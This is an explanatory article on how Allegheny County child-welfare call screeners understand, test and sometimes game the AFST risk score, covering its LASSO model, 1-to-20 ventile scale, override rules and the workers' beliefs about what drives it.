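# How caseworkers interpret, test and game opaque risk-scoring tools

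## What risk-scoring tools do in casework

Child welfare agencies take reports of suspected abuse and neglect, decide which ones to investigate, and in the most serious cases ask a court to remove a child from home. To help with these decisions, some agencies give their staff a risk score, which is a number computed from records or answers that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a specified outcome. A decision support tool is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. That person is often a frontline worker who must decide quickly and knows little about how the software produced the number. Researchers have studied how these workers interpret scores, mostly in US child welfare, and have looked most closely at the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the AFST at its child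 maltreatment hotline in August 2016. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county calls it the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

### From phone call to decision

Suppose a teacher phones the Allegheny hotline because a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The call screener, the hotline worker who takes the report, records the allegation and lists the child, any siblings, the parents and the alleged perpetrator. The agency must then assess the report, now called a referral. It can screen the referral in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without one. Pennsylvania law leaves that choice to the county for general protective service referrals, the category that the AFST covers.

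In a 2024 review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the next steps. The screening unit checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other household members. Staff look up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare files to jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and other records. Once the referral is complete, the screener runs the AFST and gets a score from 1 to 20. By then the screener has heard the allegation and had time to form a view of it.

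The screener recommends a decision and a supervisor approves or changes it. For most referrals the score comes with no instruction, but the county has set default decisions for the two ends of the scale. Under the rules in force in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol." The screener sees that label instead of the number, and the software preselects a screen-in. A score of 1 to 12 triggers a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven, and the software preselects a screen-out. Supervisors may override either default, and the department reports that they regularly do.

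Allegheny County built the tool for one decision, whether to screen in a referral, as it explained in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The score has no official role after that decision, and neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees it.

Before 2016 the county had no assessment tool, and screeners had to find and read the records themselves. According to the department, they sent nearly half of the referrals at the bottom of the risk scale for investigation and closed a quarter of those at the top without one. A model estimated the risk in this comparison, so the figures show how often the screeners' decisions differed from the model's estimates, but not which were right.

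### How a model produces a score from 1 to 20

Building a predictive model requires past cases with known outcomes. For the second version of the AFST, which went into use in late 2018, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues started with 82,211 records of referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, one for each child on each referral (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). They fitted the model to the 45,801 cases that the county had investigated, to predict whether the child would enter court-ordered care outside the home within two years. Each record had 451 variables, including the child's age, earlier referrals, a parent's months in the county jail and the mother's age when the child was born.

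The developers fitted the model on 70 percent of these cases and kept the rest to test it. Their method, LASSO, is a form of regression that discards variables which add little to the prediction. It kept 126. Each of these has a weight, and the model adds them up for every child:

total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆

Here the x's are facts about the child, such as the number of referrals in the past year or whether the child is an infant (1 for yes, 0 for no). The b's are the weights on those facts, and b₀ is a fixed starting value. A higher total means a higher predicted chance of removal.

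The next step makes the score easy to misread. The developers rank the child-referrals by predicted chance and cut the ranking into twenty groups of equal size, which statisticians call ventiles. The lowest twentieth scores 1 and the highest scores 20. An invented county with 1,000 past child-referrals, and therefore 50 in each group, might look like this:

| Score | Place in the ranking | Predicted chance of removal | Removals within two years |
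|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–50 | under 1% | 0 of 50 |
| 10 | 451–500 | 5–7% | 3 of 50 |
| 19 | 901–950 | 26–35% | 15 of 50 |
| 20 | 951–1,000 | 35–85% | 25 of 50 |

A child who scores 20 in this county belongs to the riskiest twentieth, but half of the children in that group stayed at home. The score also doesn't rise in proportion to risk. Removal was more than eight times as common at 20 as at 10, and a child with a 36 percent predicted chance of removal gets the same score as one with an 84 percent chance. Because the groups are equal in size, 50 children would still score 20 if removals fell by half and the developers redrew the groups.

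Allegheny's real figures for the top of the scale resemble the invented ones. In the test data, about 55 percent of children who scored 20 entered care within two years. Across the whole scale, the model ranks a randomly chosen child who entered care above a randomly chosen child who did not about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others.

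Screeners see one score per referral, the highest among the children on it, so a family with four children has four chances of a high score. The tool is designed so that only 15 percent of child-referrals score 18 or more, but the high-risk rule of 2019 flagged 24 percent of referrals. Fewer than half of the referrals it flagged in the test data led to a child's removal within two years.

Allegheny County's model predicts a child's removal from home, which officials and a judge decide, although the county describes the score to the public as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the worry that such a model may predict how the system responds to a family and miss the underlying danger, and they checked the scores against hospital records. After a high-risk referral, children had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury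 that other referred children had. For cancer, which abuse does not cause, the ratio was 1.23 and not statistically significant. These results support the county's description, but among non-Black children the cancer ratio was 1.68 and statistically significant, so the evidence is less clear than the overall figures suggest.

### Scores from records and scores from answers

The AFST takes most of its inputs from databases. An older and more common kind of tool computes its result from a worker's answers to a fixed list of questions. By the Allegheny department's count, about two thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of such questionnaires. In Kentucky, hotline staff complete an SDM intake assessment that produces an automated screening recommendation (Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*,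 October 2026). Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), which some states also use to set foster care payments, is another such questionnaire.

Whether workers can change the information behind a score matters more to how they handle it than the statistics do. A worker who dislikes the result of a questionnaire can go back and change a problem's rating from "moderate" to "severe", but a call screener whose tool draws on county files cannot delete a father's jail term from them.

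Some of the AFST's 126 variables, though, come from the referral that the screener has just typed in: the category of the allegation, the number of parents and alleged perpetrators, and whether a child is listed as an alleged victim or only as a child in the case. The first version left out allegations. The developers added them to the second because screeners had always relied on them, and leaving them out may have made the scores less believable to screeners. The change also gave screeners slightly more influence over the score.

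The answers workers enter in a risk-scoring tool can differ from their real assessment even when nobody intends it. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a tool that more than 30 states had adopted, with the case notes of the workers who filled it in. The scores did not match the family's risk as the workers described it in their notes. Haste, vague questions and deliberate choice could each produce such a mismatch, and the scores alone don't show which of them did.

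Most US child welfare agencies still depend on manual tools with preset questions and weights, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, published by the federal Administration for Children and Families in March 2026. The Administration's criticism of these tools is part of its campaign to get agencies to change, but its finding that most still use them is consistent with other evidence. In December 2025 it held a meeting on predictive models with 21 state and local agencies. Only four of the states present had counties that used the models, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* In June 2026 the think tank FREOPP, which favors the models, listed their users as Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, Los Angeles County, the state of Idaho and three counties in Colorado. These include Douglas County,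 Colorado, whose Decision Aide (DCDA) also gives a score from 1 to 20.

The list will probably grow. In August 2026 the federal government awarded $6 million to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation to pilot predictive models (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). The pilots last three years, and some concern hotline calls (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*).

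### Three kinds of opacity

People call a risk-scoring tool opaque in three senses, and a tool can be opaque in one sense but not another. The agency or its vendor may keep the variables and weights from the public, so that families, lawyers and journalists cannot check them. The agency may tell its own workers little about the score. Or the model may be too complicated to understand even when every detail is published.

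In Allegheny County, an outsider willing to ask could have learned more about the AFST than the call screeners who used it. The developers published the list of variables, and the county offers the weights on request. But the screeners, though trained on the tool, did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, according to researchers' interviews reported by the county's own Department of Human Services.

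The model's complexity is a separate obstacle to understanding its scores. The developers also tried a random forest, which combined 500 decision trees and ranked cases about as accurately as LASSO. They chose LASSO partly because a plain set of weights is easier to install and debug. But few people could work through 126 weights for each child in a family while a referral waits. Several of the variables also overlap, such as the separate counts of the child's referrals in the past 90, 365 and 548 days. Even with the full table of weights, a screener would struggle to explain why one family scored 17 and another 12.

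### Discretion and what workers do with a score

An agency might withhold a tool's workings from its staff for fear that they would manipulate it. That fear makes sense only because frontline workers have room to act. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats. They include social workers, police officers, teachers and others who deal directly with the public and decide how a policy applies to each person. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) take from Lipsky the idea of discretion, a worker's ability to use judgment in carrying out policy when situations are complex and uncertain. Rules can't settle in advance whether the hungry seven-year-old is neglected or simply poor, so the screener and supervisor have to judge, using the risk score as one more thing to weigh.

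An override is a human decision that goes against the tool's recommendation. An Allegheny supervisor who screens out a referral that falls under the high-risk protocol overrides the tool. A worker cannot, strictly speaking, override a score of 14, because the county attaches no recommendation to it, though the worker may well feel that the score favors one decision.

Whether an override is good or bad depends on whether the tool was right, and there are standard terms for relying on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a screener accepts a score of 19 although the file plainly belongs to a different family with the same surname. Algorithm aversion means relying too little on a useful tool, typically after seeing it err, as when the same screener discovers the mix-up and ignores every high score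 for the next month. Rates of agreement and override therefore can't prove either error on their own. One also has to know how good the scores were and what else the worker could see.

Workers who get no explanation of a score tend to form a folk theory, an informal belief about how the system works, based on experience and talk with colleagues. A screener who has seen several large families score high might conclude that the model penalizes having many children. Because the AFST displays the highest score among the children, that theory would predict the displayed score fairly well but be wrong about the cause.

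Probing means changing inputs or guessing outputs to learn how a tool behaves, without necessarily trying to change the decision. Screeners in Allegheny probed the AFST by rerunning it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores. Gaming means choosing or altering inputs to get a wanted output. For example, a screener is probing if they take an uncle off a referral to see whether the score moves and then put him back. They are gaming the tool if they leave him off because the score drops from 18 to 17, too low to trigger the high-risk protocol. If the uncle moved out last year, taking him off is a correction, although the software would record the same change.

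## Allegheny County: how call screeners learned a tool they were told little about

Most of the evidence on how Allegheny's call screeners probe the AFST comes from one study, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers spent about 37.5 hours over two visits observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's hotline office. Earlier research on the tool had mostly relied on records of past scores and decisions, which can show that a supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 17, but not how the supervisor interpreted that score.

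The researchers sat beside the screeners as they worked and asked them to think aloud, but asked no questions during calls. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which ended with the screener running the AFST and making a recommendation. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. They then interviewed all 13 workers. After the first visit, the team added questions about how workers learned what the tool does and how they discussed scores with each other, because both subjects kept coming up.

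Seven scored recommendations is a small sample. The researchers saw a little probing themselves, but most of their account of it comes from what workers told them, and they don't estimate how often it happened. But nine screeners is a large share of the workforce. The hotline had 23 call screener positions in April 2019, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

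### A published model and an uninformed staff

An outsider can read a great deal about the AFST. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) contains eight documents, including an ethical analysis, two outside evaluations and a technical report on Version 2 of the model. Virginia Eubanks, a professor at the University at Albany and one of the tool's best-known critics, has said the department deserves praise for releasing the list of variables (MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*).

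The agency deliberately told the screeners far less. Kawakami and colleagues report that the people who designed and ran the AFST worried that workers who knew too much about it would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They worried about inputs because screeners had no other way to influence the result; the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says screeners cannot alter a score by hand. The department's 2019 answers to the public don't mention this policy of withholding information, so the evidence for the policy and the reason behind it comes from the researchers' account.

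Any screener could read the list of the tool's variables on the county's website. In practice, the county withheld teaching more than documents. During the study, one screener asked the interviewer which data the tool used, though the county had already published the answer in an appendix.

The workers remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled anyone telling them which variables counted or how much. Before the launch in 2016, the county had given staff a three-hour session that outlined predictive modeling and included some practice cases. But four of the nine screeners said they had never done the job without the AFST, so they probably missed that session.

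Call screeners learned little more from the screen. Version 2 shows the score on a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, and neither the bar nor the labels for the two protocols explain the result.

An earlier survey suggests that screeners were better informed. Hornby Zeller Associates, which the county hired to evaluate the launch, surveyed them in February 2017. According to the department's summary, 89 percent understood the content of the data sources behind the score. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people. The survey used yes/no and rating-scale questions, so it probably recorded how well screeners thought they understood the tool. It also came before Version 2, which changed the data sources. The two findings can both be true, because a screener who knows that the score uses jail and behavioral health records can understand the sources without knowing which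 variables produced a score of 17.

### Guessing, talking and re-running

With so little instruction, the screeners taught themselves, partly by guessing the score before they saw it. A screener has to research the family before running the AFST and by then has some idea of what the score will be. One told Kawakami and colleagues about finding a long history in the records and betting on the score. Another recalled that colleagues would "gamble on what this score's gonna be".

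The screeners had plenty of practice. The hotline received 11,751 general protective service referrals in 2017, or about 500 for each screener position, so someone with three years in the job could have seen well over a thousand scores. Kawakami and colleagues report that the screeners' predictions were often accurate, but give no success rate. They credit Eubanks with finding the same thing earlier, in her book *Automating Inequality*. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), Eubanks describes visiting the hotline in late November 2016, soon after the launch, where she sat beside the intake screener Pat Gordon and studied the records of two poor white families from Pittsburgh.

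A correct guess is weak evidence that the guesser knows how the tool works. Suppose a family has nine past referrals and a father with a jail record. A screener who thinks only referrals matter and a screener who thinks only the jail record matters could both correctly guess a score of 17. One screener in the study said that staff constantly assumed that a single factor must be driving the score.

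Officially, one screener and one supervisor handle each referral. But the screeners share an open office, with up to 15 of them there on a weekday afternoon, and they overhear each other. One supervisor described what happens when the tool gives a 19 and nobody can find anything in the allegations to justify it: the staff stop for a brief discussion. (Under the 2019 rules a 19 appears as a number only if no child on the referral is young enough for the high-risk protocol, so the supervisor may have been speaking loosely.)

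These conversations let workers learn from each other's cases, but they can also spread mistaken ideas through the office. Because people talk most about scores that surprise them, the cases they compare are unlikely to be typical. Workers said they have fewer critical discussions than they used to because they have lost hope that their comments will change the tool.

Screeners and supervisors also described running the AFST on slightly different versions of the same referral. For example, a worker might leave out one relative, run the score, then add that person and run it again to see how much their records matter. Workers can make only small changes, because the AFST reads the saved referral and a large change would leave the official record incomplete or wrong.

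Screeners sometimes see the same comparison in their ordinary work. One recalled a mother with no history at the agency whose referral became an automatic screen-in once the father's name was added. The screener guessed that this happened because the father had children with other people who had long histories there.

One screener told the researchers that allegations have no effect on the score, then accidentally found evidence to the contrary while they watched. The screener took an existing case with an old truancy allegation, added new allegations of caregiver substance abuse and neglect, and re-ran the score, which rose. Version 2 does contain a variable for each of these categories, so the screener had good reason to reconsider. But because the screener had added both allegations at once, they could not tell which one mattered or by how much.

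Screeners learned nothing from other results. One supervisor ran a referral several times and saw the score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Kawakami and colleagues don't identify the cause. The department says a score changes whenever the underlying data change. It also reports that, early on, some variables drew on permanent tables while the details of a new call were still in temporary ones. A fault like that could change a score even though the worker had changed nothing.

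### What a re-run can reveal

Even when the data don't change, a re-run is hard to interpret. A hypothetical tool of the same general kind as the AFST adds up points for each child and converts the highest total into a score: 50–54 points give a 14, 55–59 a 15, 60–66 a 16 and 67–75 a 17. A screener adds one person to each of five referrals and compares the scores before and after.

| Person added | Highest child's total | Score on screen |
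|---|---|---|
| Uncle with a jail record | 55 → 60 | 15 → 16 |
| The same uncle, in another family | 61 → 66 | 16 → 16 |
| Stepfather, where the referral names one parent | 50 → 55 | 14 → 15 |
| The same stepfather, where it names two parents | 50 → 63 | 14 → 16 |
| Half-brother aged 15 | 52 → 68 | 14 → 17 |

The uncle adds five points in both families, but the total crosses into the next group in only one of them. A screener who tried only the other family would conclude that the uncle made no difference. This problem is worst at the top of the AFST's real scale, where a single score can cover a wide range of predicted chances. The high-risk label also hides any movement between 18 and 20.

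The stepfather's records add five points as well. But in the family whose referral already names two parents, he adds another eight, because this invented model adds points for having more than two parents on a referral. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one fact depends on another. The AFST also has a variable for more than two people identified as parents, so the same man can affect the score more on one referral than on another.

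The half-brother is the most misleading case. His arrival lowers his sister's total from 52 to 50, but he has a long history and a total of 68, and the screen shows the score of the highest-scoring child. The screener sees the score rise by three and concludes that extra children raise it, although in this model an extra child lowers every other child's total.

A screener can still learn from a re-run whether including one person, with everything in their records, changed this family's score that day. If a father has been in prison for years and has no contact with the child, and the score falls from 17 to 9 without him, the screener has a good reason to discount the 17. The comparison doesn't identify which of his records counted, and it may not hold for the next family. Separating the effects of 126 variables would take a long series of runs that changed one thing at a time, which nobody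 can do on live referrals.

### Which version the screeners were using

Whether the screeners' beliefs were right depends on which model they were using. Kawakami and colleagues don't give the dates of their visits, but they say the AFST had been in use for about half a decade, which suggests they visited in 2021. Version 2 had replaced Version 1 in late 2018. Their account confirms that the workers had Version 2, because staff spoke of the "high risk protocol", a label introduced with that version, and saw a score respond to new allegations, which Version 1 did not use. Version 2's LASSO method stayed relevant for some time afterwards, and *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) assessed the LASSO score.

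This complicates the study's comparison of workers' beliefs with the model. Kawakami and colleagues cite the developers' 2017 report for the weights, but that report describes Version 1. Vaithianathan and colleagues later published the variables in Version 2, but not the weights. The newer list can therefore show whether the model uses a fact, but usually not whether the fact raises or lowers the score. Where the study says that workers got the direction of an effect wrong, it may be comparing their beliefs with a model that the county had retired.

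### How the screeners' beliefs compare with the model

Most of the workers mentioned beliefs about the number of past referrals, the family's contact with public services, the number of people on the referral and the age of the alleged victim. They disagreed about whether the type of allegation counted.

| Belief | What the documents show | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat referrals raise the score | Version 2 counts recent referrals; Version 1 gave them positive weights | Broadly right |
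| Contact with public services raises the score | Jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records count; benefit records do not since late 2018 | Too general, and out of date on benefits |
| More people raise the score | In Version 1, more parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, and more other children lowered it | Right for adults, wrong for other children; uncertain for Version 2 |
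| Younger victims score higher | Version 1 gave more weight to young victims; Version 2 also uses age groups | Broadly right |
| Allegation type has little or no effect | Version 2 has variables for 14 categories of current allegation | Wrong for Version 2, right for Version 1 |

**Repeat referrals.** Workers had good reason to think that repeat referrals tend to raise a family's score, but they sometimes treated this as a rule. One screener said that parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other will eventually produce a score that requires an investigation. The same screener acknowledged that a long history doesn't always lead to a high score.

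The custody example may stem partly from Version 1, which used one model to predict removal from home and another to predict a further referral, and showed screeners the higher score. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that high scores on the re-referral model could reflect custody disputes, and they dropped it from Version 2. This removed the strongest reason for the belief, but repeated reports could still raise a score because the removal model still counted recent referrals.

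Many workers thought that the more contact a family had with "the system", the higher its score, which was too simple even under Version 1. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. The association depended on who received the service, what type it was, how long it lasted and how recent it was.

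Version 2 dropped all the benefit records because the current data no longer matched the data used for Version 1. A supervisor still listed public assistance among the things that affect the score. The supervisor was out of date about benefits but had some basis for suspecting that poverty affects the result. Version 2 still includes the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

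Workers also noticed that poor families and families from disadvantaged racial groups tended to get higher scores, and several were unsure whether the model used race directly, which it does not. They were right about the pattern, at least for race in the early years. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. The department attributes the gap to the association between race and many of the records the model uses.

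**Number of people.** Workers said that every additional person raised the score. This is the belief that Kawakami and colleagues report workers got partly backwards. In the documented weights, parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims raised the score, but children whom the referral did not list as victims lowered it.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this error. First, the weights for other children apply to age groups between 3 and 18 and come from Version 1. Version 2 has no simple head count. It checks, for instance, whether there are exactly three other children on the referral, and it counts parents in some age groups but not between 25 and 44. Second, larger families still have more chances of a high score, whatever the weights, because the screen shows the highest score.

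**Age.** Workers believed that younger victims got higher scores, which matched their own sense of who was in most danger. They knew there were exceptions, such as a teenager with a long history, who could score high even when staff thought the allegation was minor.

**Allegation type.** The mistakes about allegations are the most revealing, because screening staff had asked for allegations to be in the model. When the department added them, it also gave Version 2 a new display to signal that the model had changed. Some years later, one worker in the study denied that allegations counted, and three others were unsure or thought they mattered little. A likely explanation is that the launch training in 2016 taught staff that the score reflected nothing about the current allegation, which was true at the time.

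Experience gave the screeners a fair idea of the main influences on the score, but it was much less useful for recognizing when the model had changed. They also could not have worked out many of the smaller variables from experience. Version 2, for example, includes whether the call came in the morning, the father's age when the child was born and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy. Several workers wanted to know whether the tool used databases that they could not easily see. They could have learned from the published list that it used birth records.

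Even the weights could mislead a screener who looked at only one variable. Because the counts of recent referrals overlap, a model might give one of them a negative weight to offset the others. Kawakami and colleagues did not determine how well workers judged the size of any effect, and could not have done so with the evidence they had.

### Probing and one hint of gaming

Almost everything the workers described was probing, and in the example of the missing relative they put the person back afterward. Only one remark in the study comes closer to gaming. A worker who believed, correctly, that allegation type affects the score mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if this would raise the score unfairly.

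The remark partly fits the definition of gaming, since the worker was choosing inputs with the score in mind. It is harder to say whether the worker did anything improper, because sorting a phone call into categories takes judgment. A report that a father gets drunk and shouts at his son might belong under caregiver substance abuse, parent/child conflict or both. Picking the category that fits best is accurate recording, but a screener who omits drinking that the caller clearly described, to protect the family from a high score, is distorting the record. Kawakami and colleagues don't say which the worker meant, and they report no case in which holding back changed a score or a decision.

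The worker could hold back in this way only because they knew that allegations affected the score. The county's fear therefore had some basis, although one remark is not enough to show whether its policy prevented much gaming.

The county may have better evidence in its own files. It keeps AFST scores for quality checks, and the software was designed to keep a history of every run. From those records, the county could count the referrals that had several runs, see which people or allegations changed between runs, and check whether the last run included everyone on the final referral. This would help distinguish a temporary experiment from an omission that stayed in the record, though it would not show the worker's motive. Kawakami and colleagues report no such analysis.

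### Everyday algorithm auditing

The researchers compare what the screeners did to "everyday algorithm auditing", a term from a 2021 paper by Shen, DeVos and colleagues for the ways ordinary users detect, understand and question a system's behavior through daily use. In a formal audit, by contrast, specialists usually plan tests in advance. Shen, DeVos and colleagues wrote about members of large online communities who worked together to make sense of an algorithm. Kawakami and colleagues found similar behavior among a few people in one office.

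The screeners had an advantage over most outside auditors because they knew things about the families that were not in the data. A screener who has just spoken to a relative may know that the father on the referral hasn't seen the child in years. But the screeners tested whatever cases came in, changed several things at once and kept no common record of the results. They also got little feedback on how their decisions turned out. Screeners who play a guessing game with the AFST learn within seconds whether they guessed the score correctly, but not whether the score was a good guide to the child's safety.

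At least once, the staff's observations helped change the tool. Screeners using Version 1 felt that many referrals with high scores on the re-referral model were not suitable for investigation. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the scores against hospital records of children's injuries and found that the re-referral model added nothing useful to the model that predicted removal. They cite both the screeners' view and this result among their reasons for dropping the re-referral model. Version 2 kept a field in which workers could comment on a score, but when Kawakami and colleagues visited, workers said they rarely got a reply they could understand or use.

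## Allegheny County: why call screeners doubted the score and often followed it anyway

Screeners did not trust the score just because they could guess it. The workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had four main complaints. The score sometimes changed for no visible reason, it left out facts they knew, mid-range scores gave no direction, and it predicted removal within two years when they were deciding whether a child was safe now. Only some of these complaints count against the model. An accurate score can look wrong because nobody has explained it, or because it predicts something other than what the worker needs to know.

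### Scores that moved for no visible reason

Three workers, including the supervisor who watched a referral's score go from 14 to 7, came to see the AFST as unreliable or oversensitive after surprises of this kind. One of the others, a screener, said that using the tool without knowing what went into it was like "religious faith".

The change was large on the 20-point scale. A score of 14 is just below the top 30 percent of the ranking, and a 7 is just above the bottom 30 percent. The change could also affect the recommendation on the screen. Under the 2019 rules, a 14 came with no recommendation, but a 7 came with a recommendation to screen out if every child on the referral was at least 12.

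The predicted risk may have changed much less than the score. Suppose a score of 7 means about a 3 percent chance of removal and a 14 means about 11 percent. A drop from 14 to 7 is then a drop of eight percentage points, which one relative's missing records might be enough to cause. A worker who treats every point as an equal step in risk will think the model's predictions change more than they do.

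Kawakami and colleagues don't identify what caused the drop, so we can't tell from this episode whether the tool was unreliable. Both scores could have been right when they appeared if someone had updated a record between the runs, but at least one was wrong if some data had failed to load. The supervisor's suspicion was reasonable either way, because a technical fault had produced wrong scores in the tool's first year. An on-screen list of the records that had changed since the last run would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

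### Facts missing from the records

One screener described a referral whose high score seemed to come mainly from the records of the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the tool. Kawakami and colleagues call his inclusion an error. The error was in the inputs, and the model could not discount him because it does not account for what kind of relationship an adult on the referral has with the child.

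Another screener made the same point about families in general. A father on the referral may not have seen his 15-year-old son since the boy was 3. Sometimes the screener knows this, and sometimes the score goes up and the screener wonders whether the child is really in more danger. A third screener thought of a niece with three children by three fathers, "really a good mother", who would surely get a high score if anyone reported her.

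The researchers also watched a few screeners handle referrals that the screeners believed had scored high mainly because of repeated reports. Some looked like "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute report each other. In others, the screener thought the caller had misunderstood a family from a different culture.

A high score in such a case may be correct given the data the model has. Suppose that 100 families have similar records, and 40 of them later have a child removed. Twenty of the 100 have long histories only because separated parents keep reporting each other, and just two of those twenty have a child removed. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of family will predict a 40 percent chance of removal for all 100, which is right for the group as a whole but four times too high for the feuding parents and somewhat too low for everyone else. A screener who has spoken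 to the grandmother may know which kind of family this is.

Missing facts can also make a score too low. In one case the AFST gave a low score, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the staff sent the referral for investigation. So the workers used their knowledge to justify investigating families as well as to excuse them.

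The screeners could still be wrong. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report real neglect, and a screener who judged that a parent had "started a new life" after a decade without an arrest was also making a prediction. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the cases to see how the children fared, and screeners rarely could. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that before the AFST, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their recommendation, except perhaps in the very rare cases where a child died. Feedback on decisions was still scarce when Kawakami's team visited, so a screener could repeatedly discount scores on calls that seemed to come from custody disputes without learning how often that was right.

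Workers wanted a way to put what they knew into the score. One suggested being able to take some things out and see what score the person would then get. The allegation categories let workers add little of what they knew, because a category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" doesn't record the reason for the conflict.

### Scores in the middle of the scale

Workers had more trouble with scores from about 10 to 14, which appear toward the yellow part of the colored bar. One screener recalled supervisors swearing about "yellow reports" that were driving them crazy. They generally disregarded these scores, as did the caseworkers in another study, by Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

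Most referrals came with a number and no advice. Under the 2019 rules, Vaithianathan and colleagues report, 72 percent fell under neither protocol.

Some families do fall in the middle of the scale, so a tool that never gave mid-range scores would be less accurate. But a 12 is little help to a screener who has to choose between two options, and the tool gave no reasons that might have made the score more useful. A family could score 12 because of three referrals in the past 90 days or because of a parent's old jail term, and a screener might respond differently to each. Workers asked for this kind of context, which would have helped them decide what to check even though it wouldn't have made a 12 more decisive.

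When the score didn't indicate what to do, staff relied on other considerations. The researchers watched a supervisor screen out a referral that scored 13, partly to spare caseworkers the work of investigating it.

### Removal in two years or safety now

Supervisors and call screeners said that they decide on evidence of immediate danger to a child, while the AFST predicts risk over the next two years. The department had long argued about this difference. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director said that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation" and that getting them to trust the score was a process.

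The designers wanted the score to draw screeners' attention to a family's history. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so screeners decide only on other referrals, which mostly concern neglect. In neglect cases, the danger can build up over many incidents that each look minor. A screener who considers only today's allegation might close the tenth report about a family as readily as the first.

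Some workers still rejected the idea of investigating a family because of a two-year forecast. One supervisor gave the example of a truant teenager. Records from several programs produce a high score, but the only allegation is that a 15- or 16-year-old is missing school, which the supervisor didn't think put the child at high risk. Acting on the score would send a caseworker to the home when nothing in the current report justifies a visit.

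One screener had two further objections. The first was that the agency's own involvement raises the chance of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". This objection has some merit. As Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it, the AFST predicts the risk of removal if the agency screens the referral in. It doesn't estimate what will happen to the child if the agency screens it out, and a screener needs some idea of both to decide whether an investigation would do any good.

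The screener's second objection was that the tool kept flagging families the agency had already investigated repeatedly, although administrators had presented it as a way to find families who would otherwise be missed. A tool trained on agency records will more easily identify families who have many of them.

This dispute is about what should justify an investigation, so more accurate predictions would not settle it. But poor instruction was part of the trouble. Several workers accepted that a longer forecast could complement their own focus on immediate safety, but they did not know how to combine the two and had no guidance on cases such as a mild allegation with a score of 17. One supervisor also worried that screeners might take "risk" to mean immediate danger.

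### Why workers followed scores they distrusted

A few staff said they ignored the tool because they distrusted it. One screener hated it and thought it should have no role. Another often agreed with the score but said, "I decide whatever I think." Most staff described the tool's role as minor.

Yet workers also described strong reasons to follow the score. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode the high-risk defaults, which workers called mandatory screen-ins. Workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that someone was watching to make sure staff assigned most of the high-risk referrals for investigation. When a screener asked whether they had to assign a referral with a mild allegation and a high-risk label, a supervisor would talk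 it through with them, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes agreed with the AFST against their own judgment. Kawakami and colleagues report how workers felt and mention no one the county disciplined, so managers may have intended less pressure than staff perceived. Uncertainty about how many overrides were allowed probably added to the pressure. Supervisors who have to guess the limit will tend to stay well below it and make fewer overrides than they would if they knew that one in four was acceptable.

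The paperwork also gave workers a reason to follow a high score. A supervisor had to write an explanation to screen out a high-risk referral. The designers meant this step to make people stop and think, but workers found it tedious, and some may have followed the default to avoid it. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that nobody needed a supervisor's approval to investigate a referral under the low-risk protocol. The rules therefore made it easier to override the tool to open an investigation than to avoid one.

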